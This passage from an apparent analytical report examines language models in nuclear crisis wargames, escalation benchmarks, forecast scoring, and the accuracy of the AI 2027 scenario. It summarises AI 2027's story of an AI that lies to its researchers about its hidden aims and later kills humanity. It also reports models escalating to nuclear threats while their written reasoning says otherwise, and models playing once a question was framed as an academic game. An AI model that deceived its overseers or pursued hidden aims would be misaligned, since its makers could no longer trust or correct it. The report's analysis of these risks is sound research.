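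The breach rates depend partly on the options provided, because a model can pick a civilian target only if the designer offers one, and even random choices would produce a high breach rate if many of the options were civilian targets. The comparison between models is more reliable because they faced the same options. Drinkall does not claim to predict how proprietary systems adapted for military use would behave. All three models are also old by now, so the method of measurement is more useful than the scores.

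*Introducing NDM Bench*, published on 3 December 2026, presents the largest and most recent test. Scale AI, one of the contractors on Thunderforge, built the benchmark with CSIS. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, and eight leading models gave about 380,000 responses. When asked how far to escalate, some models recommended an escalatory nuclear option about 23 per cent of the time and others 8 per cent.

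The benchmark also measured consistency, which a single game can't show. When the researchers asked a model the same escalation question five times, it gave the same answer every time for only 43 per cent of questions on average. The figure was 72 per cent for the most consistent model and 25 per cent for the least consistent. An officer who acts on a single answer may not know that asking again would have produced different advice.

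The country being advised affected how often models chose a nuclear option more than language that pushed towards a strike did. Models chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of responses when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Adding language that raised the pressure to strike changed the rate by at most about 8 percentage points. Scale AI says the benchmark cannot show whether such gaps are biases or sensible responses to different situations. North Korea is much weaker than the United States in conventional arms, so a strategist might well give it different advice. But an American planner who asks a model what North Korea will do is treating the model's advice as a prediction of the country's behaviour, and needs to know which explanation is right.

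The language of a prompt can also affect what a model recommends. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike? Try Asking It in Japanese* (2026) tested nine models in a contest over an invented resource named oranium, using prompts that differed only in language. Each round, the players pick a level of pressure from 0 to 10, where 10 is a nuclear launch. Only one side has nuclear weapons, and launching them wins the game.

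In the same study, several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine played when the researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic game. This is a problem for all of these tests, because they measure what a model does after the framing has led it to play. The results are relevant to an army that would word its questions the same way, but they may exaggerate the risk when an officer asks a model directly.

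### Where the escalation comes from

By the autumn of 2026, researchers had run simulated crises in which some models used nuclear weapons freely, others mainly discussed cooperation, and one played Russia without mentioning nuclear weapons. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) described a game that moved from restraint to nuclear war when they changed one part of it.

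League and Dawson's game has two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, in a military crisis over an old border dispute. In the first version, the players set their own goals and described their moves freely. The states avoided war, though there were some nuclear demonstrations. In the second version, Red had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the states again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, Red was explicitly told to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear weapons were soon used.

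Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, argue that models learn to escalate because they are trained on writing about nuclear war that is full of coercion and deterrence and contains much less about calming a crisis. League and Dawson suggest instead that the objectives of the game produce the escalation. They do not claim to have shown this, since they ran each version only a few times.

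Their wider argument has five steps:

1. A wargame supports a general claim only if its designers control the variables, run it often enough to rule out chance, and compare it with a baseline.
2. Games with human players seldom meet that standard. Players and adjudicators differ from one session to the next, and even a well-funded programme could not afford all the sessions needed.
3. Language models can supply the missing runs.
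4. Models may also have biases that come from their design or their training data. Repetition averages out random variation between runs, but it leaves in place a bias that every run shares.
5. A high rate of escalation over many runs therefore does not reveal its own cause, which could be the model, the prompt, the rules or the adjudicator.

The fourth step is the most important because running a biased model more times does not correct its bias. Suppose real leaders would use nuclear weapons in 5 per cent of crises like this one, and the model does so in 40 per cent. With ten runs, the researcher might see nuclear weapons used in anything from one run to seven. With 10,000 runs, the result would almost certainly fall between 39 and 41 per cent. The extra runs measure the model's behaviour more precisely, but they tell the researcher nothing more about what real leaders would do.

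A bias shared across runs of a language model ruins an estimate of what leaders would do. If a military is testing a model it plans to consult, however, that bias is what the test should find, and more runs help to find it. Both kinds of study go wrong if they attribute behavior to the model that the rules of the game caused. A military could then reject a good adviser because the rules led it to escalate, or accept a bad one because it was tested only in games with little pressure to escalate.

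League and Dawson compare their results with those of other studies, and write that Payne found tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of simulations. In Payne's breakdown of the nuclear thresholds, 95 per cent is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, and the models used tactical weapons in 64 to 86 per cent of their appearances. Both figures differ greatly from the results of League and Dawson's first two versions. League and Dawson say this could be because their players had no set goals or because the players could write any move they liked instead of choosing from a menu, but they do not know which mattered.

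The objective and the model may both help explain Red's behavior. Red had instructions to settle the dispute on its terms, which a player could try to do by bargaining, bribery or a blockade. If the model turned to nuclear weapons instead, its training may have made that choice likely once the objective gave it a reason to compete. Human players with the same instructions might have done the same, but nobody has tested this.

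League and Dawson propose a scientific campaign in which researchers would calibrate both the AI players and the games they play. It might start with the two differences they name: whether players have a set objective, and whether they choose moves freely or from a menu. A researcher could build four versions of the crisis, one for each combination, and run each several hundred times. If escalation depended on the objective in both formats, the researcher could rule out the menu as the cause. Repeating all four versions with several models would show whether the models respond alike, and giving some versions to human experts would provide the missing baseline.

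When a language model referees a crisis game, its rulings need separate testing. If it treats every blockade as provoking an armed response, cautious players will end up in wars they did not choose. Wargamers have refereed games for decades, and *Thumb on the scale* (2026) draws on their practices to improve evaluations in which an AI is the judge. For a crisis game, a researcher could give the same moves to several referees, some of them human, and compare the rulings.

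Such checks are becoming more urgent because armed forces seem keener to automate refereeing than any other part of a wargame. War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, reports that a few seminars there have used language models to speed up adjudication. Small Wars Journal describes US Air Force exercises in which AI cut adjudication time from hours to minutes.

### The case for simulated players

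The best argument for simulating crises with language models is that the same crisis can be replayed many times. Generals who have played a crisis once can't play it again as though it were new, because they remember how it ended. A model can start afresh every time, so a researcher can change one sentence of the briefing, keep everything else the same and run the game another thousand times. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) makes this case for Snow Globe, a system that automates games in which players describe their moves in words. Before such systems, only games with rigid rules were easy to replay in large numbers.

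Cheaper games could also bring in more people. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* describes wargaming as costly and opaque, and presents generative AI as a possible way for academics, civil servants and ordinary citizens to run their own games. Wider participation would be valuable, but people who all used the same model would share its blind spots.

Simulated players also leave a complete record, which human wargames don't produce because players don't write down every thought. In *Shall we play a game?*, his essay about the study, Payne (2026) explains that he wanted to know why the models acted as they did as well as what they did. The models produced more than 750,000 words of reasoning, about three times the recorded deliberations of President Kennedy's advisers during the Cuban missile crisis.

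A model's written reasons are a valuable record, but they may not describe what led to its moves. In one of Payne's games, Claude wrote that it might be giving too little weight to the risks of escalation, and in the same turn it threatened strategic nuclear strikes. Readers can still check whether the stated reasons predict later moves.

A mixed format avoids some of these problems. The CIA's (2025) journal article about Snow Globe describes a game in which six human players worked with AI agents that had each been given a set temperament. The agency wants a quick way to test how its officers work with AI. This format does not require assuming that the model resembles a person, because the subject is a real officer using a real model. Six players are far too few to measure anything, and the article presents its favourable findings as preliminary, but larger versions would come closest to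 the situation of a commander taking a machine's advice.

### What a clean record cannot certify

In *Shall We Play a Game?*, Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 100 unclassified studies of AI in wargames. They expected models to match and eventually surpass human experts at strategic planning, and called for more safety research. In *Position*, Matlin (2026) takes a stricter view of present use, arguing that a wargame using language models should not inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case, which is a documented argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use.

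He names five ways these games can fail. The first is decision laundering, where a commander who already wanted to strike could cite a favourable simulation as though it were independent analysis, much as an analyst's guess gained authority from the standard format of an intelligence report.

The second problem is that if nobody knows why the referee model ruled that an attack succeeded, it is impossible to tell whether the plan was good or the ruling was too lenient.

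In the third, role collapse, a model stops playing the part it was given. The model playing Russia may have shown a mild form of this when it proposed a UN conference on the Arctic environment. Wolfe thought the proposal looked like diplomacy for its own sake, unconnected to any Russian aim.

The fourth failure, escalation through adjudication, comes from the referee rather than the players. Matlin worries that in open-ended games, what the models write determines both what an actor attempts and what then happens in the simulation. If one model plays both sides and also referees, the same bias can affect both sides' moves and the referee's rulings.

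The last failure is one of strategic imagination. It is the hardest to detect because the evidence for it is a move that nobody made. Schelling valued games for the surprises they produce, but a model playing against a copy of itself is a poor source of surprises, however many times it plays.

Matlin concludes that open-ended wargames are useful today as stress tests for models that might influence decisions. They can expose failures, but they are not a safety case. A single game in which a model recommends bombing a hospital shows that this can happen, whereas a thousand games without such a recommendation rule out only rates above about 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If armed forces asked the model 10,000 similar questions a year, a rate of 0.3 per cent would mean about 30 such recommendations.

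Even the figure of 0.3 per cent applies only to questions like those in the test. GPT-5.2's restraint without a deadline did not predict how it would play with one, and League and Dawson's Red was peaceful until they gave it an objective. An army that wanted to rely on a clean test record would have to show that real crises would contain no such change, and planners are least able to guarantee the conditions of a crisis.

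## What scenarios can show and what forecasts can show

A forecast refers to a real event and a date, so people can score it against what happens. If a language model uses nuclear weapons in 30 of 100 simulated crises, the result refers to neither, so it does not forecast a 30 per cent chance of nuclear war. A scenario exercise, however good its story, succeeds only if it gives planners something new to check, such as a gap in their plan, something they had overlooked that the plan depends on, or an assumption that fails.

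### Scoring a forecast

The most common measure is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. For a yes-or-no question, the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better and zero is perfect. (Brier's original formula gives twice this number.)

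The invented 70 per cent forecast about BAE Systems' naval data link scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the company confirms the AI by the deadline, and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who answers "50 per cent" to every question always scores 0.25.

Because the errors are squared, forecasters expect their best score when they report the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70 per cent and reports it expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Claiming certainty would raise the expected score to 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30, which is worse.

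A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since events with a 70 per cent chance should fail to happen three times in ten. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), describes a 2025 survey that asked experts whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of them gave it an 81 per cent chance and another quarter only 30 per cent. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). If that solution holds up, an answer of 81 per cent scores 0.04 and one of 30 per cent scores 0.49, where lower is better. It would still take dozens of such questions to show that the first group are better forecasters.

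### Can a scenario be wrong?

Designers sometimes answer criticism by saying that "it is only a scenario". This defence has three premises: that the designer isn't predicting anything, that only a prediction can be wrong, and that an exercise without predictions needs no evidence about how likely its events are.

Scenarios are usually written as illustrations, as Johnson's two fictional wars over Taiwan were. A designer who presents a scenario as an illustration can't also cite its ending as evidence that such a war is likely.

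The second premise is false, because a scenario contains many claims that aren't predictions. Some describe the present, and a scenario which says that American warning practice accepts an alarm from a single sensor system is already wrong. Others can be checked for consistency with each other, like the dates in Johnson's story, which don't match. Others are conditional, such as "If State A's cabinet thinks the attack was deliberate, it retaliates." That claim would be in serious doubt if a real cabinet in that position held back, or if most teams of experienced players did.

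The conclusion of an exercise can also be wrong, even if the exercise predicts nothing. The conclusion of the exercise about the Chinese ship was that only the late review kept Americans from boarding. That would be false if an investigation found that a commander had already called off the operation because of bad weather.

Omissions from a scenario are harder to detect. A missing branch becomes apparent only if another group thinks of it or events take that path. Many conditional claims also go unchecked because the condition never occurs, as with the tree that began with a Saudi takeover of the Emirates.

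A defence ministry could measure how well its scenario exercises help teams find faults in a plan. It could take an old plan, plant ten faults in it, and give it to 40 teams. Half would run a scenario exercise on the plan, and the rest would spend the same number of hours reading it. The ministry would then count how many faults each team found and how many sound parts of the plan it wrongly criticised. If the exercise teams found no more faults than the readers, the ministry would have good reason to drop the exercise. The test can't cover faults the ministry has never thought of, but it is stricter than asking participants whether the exercise was useful.

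The third premise fails as soon as someone spends money because of the exercise. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million and would certainly prevent a loss of $10 billion if the scenario came true. It is worth buying only if the scenario has more than a 0.5 per cent chance of happening. An official who buys it has judged the scenario to be at least that likely, even if no one wrote down a number.

### How detail distorts probability

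If the designer leaves out a scenario's probability, readers supply their own, and a detailed story tends to raise their estimates. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In July 1982 they questioned 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations at some point in 1983. The other group gave higher estimates for the same suspension combined with a Soviet invasion of Poland.

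The invasion and the suspension of relations together can't be more likely than the suspension alone, because every case in which both happen is also a case in which relations are suspended. Yet the average estimate was 0.47 per cent for both and 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone. The invasion makes the suspension easier to imagine by supplying a reason for it. By contrast, when a designer multiplies probabilities along a path, each extra step can only lower the total or leave it unchanged.

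In the best-known version of the experiment, students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned about discrimination. Asked which was more probable, 85 per cent chose "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" over "bank teller". Critics reasonably object that readers may take the plain "bank teller" to mean one who isn't a feminist, but this can't explain the Istanbul result, because each analyst there saw only one of the two statements.

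Asking for counts instead of percentages can reduce the error. Tversky and Kahneman asked people what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one, and 65 per cent of respondents gave a higher figure for the combination. Only 25 per cent did when asked how many men out of 100 fell into each group. So a designer who wants estimates from players should ask, "In how many of 100 crises like this would the cabinet retaliate?"

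Tetlock, who followed the predictions of 284 experts for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), found a related problem in the two experiments that Artner and colleagues cite. He asked specialists to estimate the probabilities of various futures for Canada, including the secession of Quebec, and for Japan. They then worked through more detailed stories of how each future might come about and estimated the probabilities again. The futures excluded one another and covered every possibility, so the probabilities should have added up to one, but after the exercise they added up to more.

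The effect was strongest among the experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas and usually forecast better than "hedgehogs", who explain most events with one big idea. The foxes could see how each story might come true, so they raised its probability. In an invented example, an expert might start with 50, 30 and 20 per cent for three futures and end with 60, 45 and 35, a total of 140. Dividing each by 1.4 gives about 43, 32 and 25 per cent, which add up to 100, but this doesn't make them accurate, because the best-told story may still have gained the most.

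Breaking a possibility into parts can also correct an underestimate. In an experiment by Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994), Stanford students estimated that natural causes accounted for 58 per cent of American deaths. Their separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73 per cent, which was closer to the true figure of about 92 per cent. Detail is most misleading when one branch has far more of it than the others. Designers of military exercises usually describe the path to war at length and the peaceful outcome in a sentence, which is likely to make war seem more probable. Collecting estimates before anyone hears the story, and requiring them to add up to 100 per cent, would reduce this bias.

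### Where forecasting fails

Forecasting has different weaknesses, and the worst of them affect the events military planners care about most. Suppose the true chance of nuclear use is 1 per cent a year. One forecaster says 1 per cent every year, and another says 0.1 per cent. There is a 90 per cent chance that ten years will pass without nuclear use, in which case the second forecaster gets the better score despite understating the danger tenfold. Even after 50 years, there is a 60 per cent chance that nuclear weapons have not been used and the second forecaster is still ahead.

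Forecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often something has happened in similar cases. The research group Convergence Analysis points out that many questions about catastrophic risk from AI have no set of similar cases. A nuclear crisis in which both sides take advice from language models has none either. The group also cites an analysis which found that forecasts in a 2019 tournament on AI progress, run by the forecasting website Metaculus, narrowly beat chance.

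Even when a forecast has a date, a small change in the question can move that date by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers put an even chance on "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047. For "full automation of labor", which sounds similar, the median date was 2116. A planner who quoted only one date could make the same researchers seem either alarmed or relaxed.

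Forecasters also build their records mostly on questions that resolve quickly. One example is ForecastBench, a continuing comparison of human and AI forecasters. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues that the questions resolved so far favour short-range topics with plenty of data, where AI has an advantage. Good Judgment has an interest in this argument because it sells the services of superforecasters, people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. But the argument is sound, since skill at predicting next month's oil price may not carry over to predicting a war.

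AI has been catching up quickly with top human forecasters. In mid-2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* put the best AI systems at about 31 on a scale where top professionals scored 36, and predicted parity in about six months. Some top human forecasters were no longer confident that they could beat AI. Cheap, skilled forecasts would let a ministry ask thousands of questions instead of dozens. But the most important questions are about rare events, and forecasts of those would remain almost impossible to score because the events happen so seldom.

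Forecasts of AI progress are the clearest recent failure. In October 2026, Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it the most. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
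| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for both tests were higher than most forecasters' but still far too low. He attributes much of his error to uncertainty about whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue. He often picked a figure halfway between the fast trend and the slow one, but the fast trend continued.

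The misses are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because a single wrong belief about the trend could produce errors on all four questions. Other forecasters did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey in which the median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close to the results, although forecasters guessed about 20 points too low on Cybench, a hacking test.

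Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. A planner should therefore separate forecasts of what AI can do from forecasts of what organisations will do with it. Todd's results are strong evidence against a defence plan that assumes AI will stay weak until 2030, but much weaker evidence against Steckler's claim that armed forces will be slow to adopt it.

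### *AI 2027*, a scenario with dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) combines the two methods in a scenario full of dated, measurable claims. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month. According to the summary, OpenBrain automates coding and then most of its AI research during 2027, and China steals the company's best model. Researchers then discover that OpenBrain's AI has been lying to them about work that could expose its hidden aims.

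At that point the story branches. In one ending, the company keeps racing China, the US government deploys the AI throughout the military, and the AI eventually kills everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the government brings in outside researchers, who help build an AI that obeys a small committee, and the United States makes a deal with China's AI.

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote of AI 2027 that "Our goal is predictive accuracy", so they can't defend it as only a scenario. But they also described it as one of many possible futures, and later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for human-level AI, while their median dates were somewhat later. For example, a forecaster might give 5 per cent to the years before 2027, 20 per cent to 2027, 15 per cent to 2028, 12 per cent to 2029 and less to each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the median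 is 2029, when the total first passes 50 per cent, and the forecaster sees an 80 per cent chance that 2027 is wrong.

Kokotajlo and colleagues also wrote the two endings in different ways. They wrote the racing ending by continuing the story one period at a time, without aiming for a particular result. They then wrote the other ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. The first is therefore closer to a forecast, while the second shows what it might take to reach an outcome chosen in advance. This process gives no reason to think the two are equally likely.

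The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, published the first results in early 2026 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. It used a "pace of progress" measure rather than a Brier score, with 1 meaning on schedule and 0.5 meaning half as fast as the scenario. Progress was about 65 per cent as fast as predicted, but that result depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 dealt with computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Averaging by category gave 58 to 66 per cent, while counting each prediction separately gave a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent. The group preferred categories so that computing power would not dominate. That is reasonable, but critics and admirers of the scenario could each choose the figure that suits them.

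Most of the scenario's descriptive predictions for 2025 were also accurate, including that coding agents would be useful but unreliable. One clear error was putting OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals, when the leading American companies were within about two months of one another.

In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimated pace to between 70 and 90 per cent. It also judged the story's "China Wakes Up" section to be more of a miss, since there was no sign that the Chinese government had merged its AI projects and made computing power a top priority. The largest numerical error was in predicting how prominent AI would be in public opinion. Both misses are relevant to military planners because they concern governments and voters, whose behaviour matters more in a crisis than benchmark results. Two misses are too few, however, to show that the method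 always does worse at predicting people than machines.

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI, then estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the increase. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their models had given such a speed-up less than a 4 per cent chance. A forecaster who gives a 4 per cent chance to an event that then happens scores 0.92, close to the worst possible. But this miss depends on METR's estimate, and METR would not have been surprised by any figure between 1.3 and 3 times the historical rate. A figure near the bottom of that range would shrink or remove the five-month lead.

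The group had moved its forecasts several times by then, including to later dates during 2025. In the spring of 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, all the forecasters in the group expected an AI that outperforms human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed development. Changing a forecast when the evidence changes is good practice, but a group that has published both early and late dates can later point to whichever was right. Anyone scoring the group's forecasts should therefore include every version.

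Todd considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, which was too low, as Anthropic was then earning at a rate of about $65 billion. Outside critics have challenged the model used to produce its dates.

These results don't show whether the later part of the story is right. Nobody has yet faced the decision at the branch point, and the AI's hidden aims are especially hard to check. A reader who commented on the first set of results noted that nobody can grade a claim that a model is "aligned" (shares its makers' aims) until something goes wrong. A good record on coding and revenue is some reason to take the story seriously, but very weak evidence about whether an AI would attack its makers or how a president would respond.

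### Joining the two methods

Scenarios can help forecasters find questions worth asking, as Convergence Analysis recommends. J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock described one way to do this in *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020), an article in Foreign Affairs. Planners first write several scenarios, then choose a cluster of short-term questions for each, whose answers would suggest that the world was moving towards it. For the scenario in which AI exposes missile submarines, a cluster might include:

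- Will any navy publicly claim to have followed a rival's missile submarine for more than 72 hours by the end of 2028?
- Will the United States increase the share of its warheads on bombers by then?
- Will any government announce an undersea sensor network that uses AI to track submarines?

No single answer would settle whether submarines can still hide, but if forecasters raised their probabilities for all three questions, a planner would have a reason to re-examine the assumption years before it failed. Because each question attaches a probability to an indicator, the forecasters also build a record that others can score. The real event may be secret, though, because a navy that could follow submarines would have good reason not to announce it.

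The Forecasting Research Institute has a method for finding the questions whose answers would change people's minds most. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), it interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and produced 75 questions about the risk that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much the answer to each question would change their view of that risk. On average, the questions that would be answered by 2030 were about nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting websites.

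An example with invented figures shows how the answer to a forecasting question can be informative. A planner thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that missile submarines will be easy to find by 2040. The planner puts the chance that some navy follows one for three days by 2028 at 60 per cent if they will be easy to find by 2040, and at 10 per cent if they won't. The overall chance that this happens by 2028 is therefore 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.15. If it happens, the planner's estimate that submarines will be easy to find rises to 0.06 ÷ 0.15, or 40 per cent. If it doesn't, the estimate falls to about 5 per cent. A question about next year's submarine budget might move the estimate by only a percentage point in either direction, so it would hardly be worth asking.

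The institute measured how much forecasters expected to change their minds, and only eight took part. No one will know whether they would change their minds that much, or be right to, until the questions resolve.

Sarma and colleagues offer similar advice to the US government. They wrote about human-level AI in general, but their reasoning also applies to military AI. They want planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios and to spend less time debating exact probabilities. They say planners should prepare for futures that are "plausible, consequential, and challenging", as planners already do for a war over Taiwan, and agree in advance on observable events that would make them reconsider. Language models drafted most of the text, and the human authors corrected several kinds of error, including citations of papers that didn't exist.

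Preparing for a scenario without estimating its probability is sensible where preparation is cheap. But planners still need some probability estimates, because a good writer can produce more plausible and alarming scenarios than any ministry can afford to prepare for. In Tetlock's research, "foxes", the experts who draw on many ideas rather than one big one, easily came to see each new scenario as likely.

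Sarma and colleagues also recommend asking conditional questions. An official who hears that an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening learns little about whether a particular action would change that chance. After the near-boarding of the Chinese ship, an official might ask for two forecasts of the chance that a false AI report will lead US forces to board a foreign ship by the end of 2028. The first would assume that the military requires analysts to check AI output against the original intelligence, and the second that it doesn't. If forecasters answered 2 per cent and 6 per cent, the official would have an estimate of how much the rule reduces the risk.

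Such pairs have two weaknesses. Only one of the conditions will come true, so nobody can score the other forecast. The two conditions may also differ in ways other than the rule. If the Pentagon adopted the rule only after another near miss, the rule would be associated with dangerous times, and a forecaster might honestly give a higher probability with the rule than without it. An army could avoid both problems by choosing at random which commands adopt the rule first. Forecasters would then predict something common enough to count, such as how many false reports analysts catch before sending them out.

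### Judging a war as it unfolded

War rarely allows a clean test of forecasts, but a language model can be tested more fairly on a war that began after its training ended than on an earlier one. A model asked to predict the Cuban missile crisis has already been trained on accounts of how it ended. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) avoided this problem by using the opening of the 2026 war with Iran. It tested models at 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March, giving them only news published up to each one. The models answered 42 questions whose answers could later be checked, three to five for each moment, and five open-ended questions.

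Li and colleagues found that the models often based their answers on incentives, deterrence and material limits rather than on political rhetoric. Before the fighting began, some predicted escalation. Early in the war, the models predicted that it would soon be contained, but as the days passed they increasingly predicted a long regional struggle. They were more reliable on economic and logistical questions than on political ones involving many actors.

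If that last difference is real, it matters for crisis planning, because whether a rival's strike was deliberate is a political question of this kind. But the evidence for it is thin. Only two of the 11 moments were mainly economic and only two were mainly about political signals (the choice of a new supreme leader and an Iranian apology to neighbouring countries), so each group has at most ten checkable questions.

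The choice of moments also makes it hard to judge how well the models forecast. Li and colleagues picked turning points in hindsight, partly by asking five people in the region what they remembered most vividly, and left out most quiet days. If the war grew worse after eight of 11 such moments, a model that always predicted escalation would be right 73 per cent of the time without analysing the events. Choosing the dates in advance, say every Monday at noon, would remove this advantage.

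Li and colleagues don't present their study as a forecasting test. The war was still going on when they finished on 18 March, and some answers were "not yet" rather than "no". They saved the models' responses so that others could compare them with later events. This record also prevents anyone from rewriting the forecasts afterwards. Organisers of exercises could do the same by publishing the players' dated expectations before the outcome is known.

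The table sets out how each method handles the questions a planner is likely to ask.

| Question | Scenario exercise | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Which assumptions does this plan depend on? | Yes, if the designers change them one at a time | No |
| Have we missed a way the plan could fail? | It can find one, but can't show that none remain | No, because someone has to think of the event first |
| How likely is a defined event by a set date? | No | Yes, most reliably for near dates and events with many past cases |
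| How likely is nuclear war this year? | No | It gives a number that decades of peace would barely test |
| Whose judgement should we trust? | No, though it exposes people's reasoning | Yes, after many scored questions of a similar kind |
| Would this safeguard help? | It shows which of the listed paths the safeguard would block | Only through conditional questions, half of which nobody can score |
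| Which future are we heading towards? | It supplies the indicators | It supplies the probability of each indicator |
| What would a rival's leaders do? | It shows what the players or models did in the role | It gives odds, but with few past cases to base them on |

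## Opening the assumptions to outside researchers

When organisers publish only the conclusion of an exercise, readers have to trust the assumptions behind it. Inspectability is the degree to which an outsider can see, check and change those assumptions. A practical way to judge it is to ask what an outsider could do with the published files.

| An outsider can | The organisers need to publish |
|---|---|
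| Read the assumptions | The assumption register and the full scenario text |
| Trace each assumption to a source | A source and an evidence label for every entry, and a revision log of what changed, when and why |
| Rerun the exercise | The rules and briefings, the prompts or code, the players' moves and the adjudication notes |
| Change an assumption and see whether the result changes | The same files in a form that others can edit, with permission to edit them |

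How an outside researcher can rerun an exercise depends on who made the moves. If people did, new players won't repeat their choices, but the researcher can apply the published rules to the recorded moves and check whether the adjudicators followed them. If a language model did, the researcher needs the exact version. Companies retire old models, so the organisers should save the outputs too.

An exercise can pass a later test but fail an earlier one. For example, anyone can run a program that contains the number 0.1 without learning why its designer chose that value.

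### One register entry

In the exercise about the false report on a Chinese ship, the most fragile assumption was that the layers of review fail independently. A complete entry for it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Each of three layers of review has an even chance of catching a false report, whatever the other layers do |
| Used for | The estimate that one false report in eight leads to a boarding |
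| Source | None; the designer invented the figures |
| Evidence label | Speculative |
| Load-bearing? | Yes; if it fails, review may not stop most false reports |
| What would show it false | In a trial with planted errors, later reviewers catch far fewer of the errors an analyst has missed than of errors sent straight to them |
| Indicator | Later reviewers rarely open the original intelligence |
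| Result if changed | If each later layer misses 80 per cent of what reaches it, 32 per cent of false reports lead to a boarding |
| Revisions | None since the first version |

A reader can see at once that the assumption has no source, redo the multiplication, and try a figure other than 80 per cent.

### The *AI 2027* timelines model

The dispute over the dates in *AI 2027*, the story of a race to superhuman AI, shows what outsiders can do with published files. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, April 2025) provides a model meant to support those dates, along with its code and a table of reasons for each figure. The model estimates when a leading company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

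The simpler of the model's two versions extends a trend in time horizons. An AI with an 80 per cent time horizon of one hour succeeds at 80 per cent of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The model starts with a horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45 per cent chance that the doubling time would stay constant, a 45 per cent chance that each doubling would take 10 per cent less time than the one before, and a 10 per cent chance that growth would slow.

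Two months later, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, a computational physicist writing under the pseudonym titotal (2025) worked out the equation for the accelerating curve, which the forecasters had described only in words. The first doubling of the time horizon takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, so the total never exceeds 4.5 ÷ 0.1, or 45 months, however many doublings there are. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, wherever it starts. A Reddit user had already changed the starting horizon in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds and found that the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026.

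The forecasters replied in December 2025 in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, arguing that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because in their theory doublings are slower for weaker AI. By that rule, an AI with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds would need about 16 years for its first doubling and about 160 years to reach an infinite horizon. This removes the absurd result, but it doesn't explain why each doubling should be 10 per cent faster rather than 5 or 20. The original model also treated the 10 per cent as certain, though Lifland added a range in May, before titotal published the critique.

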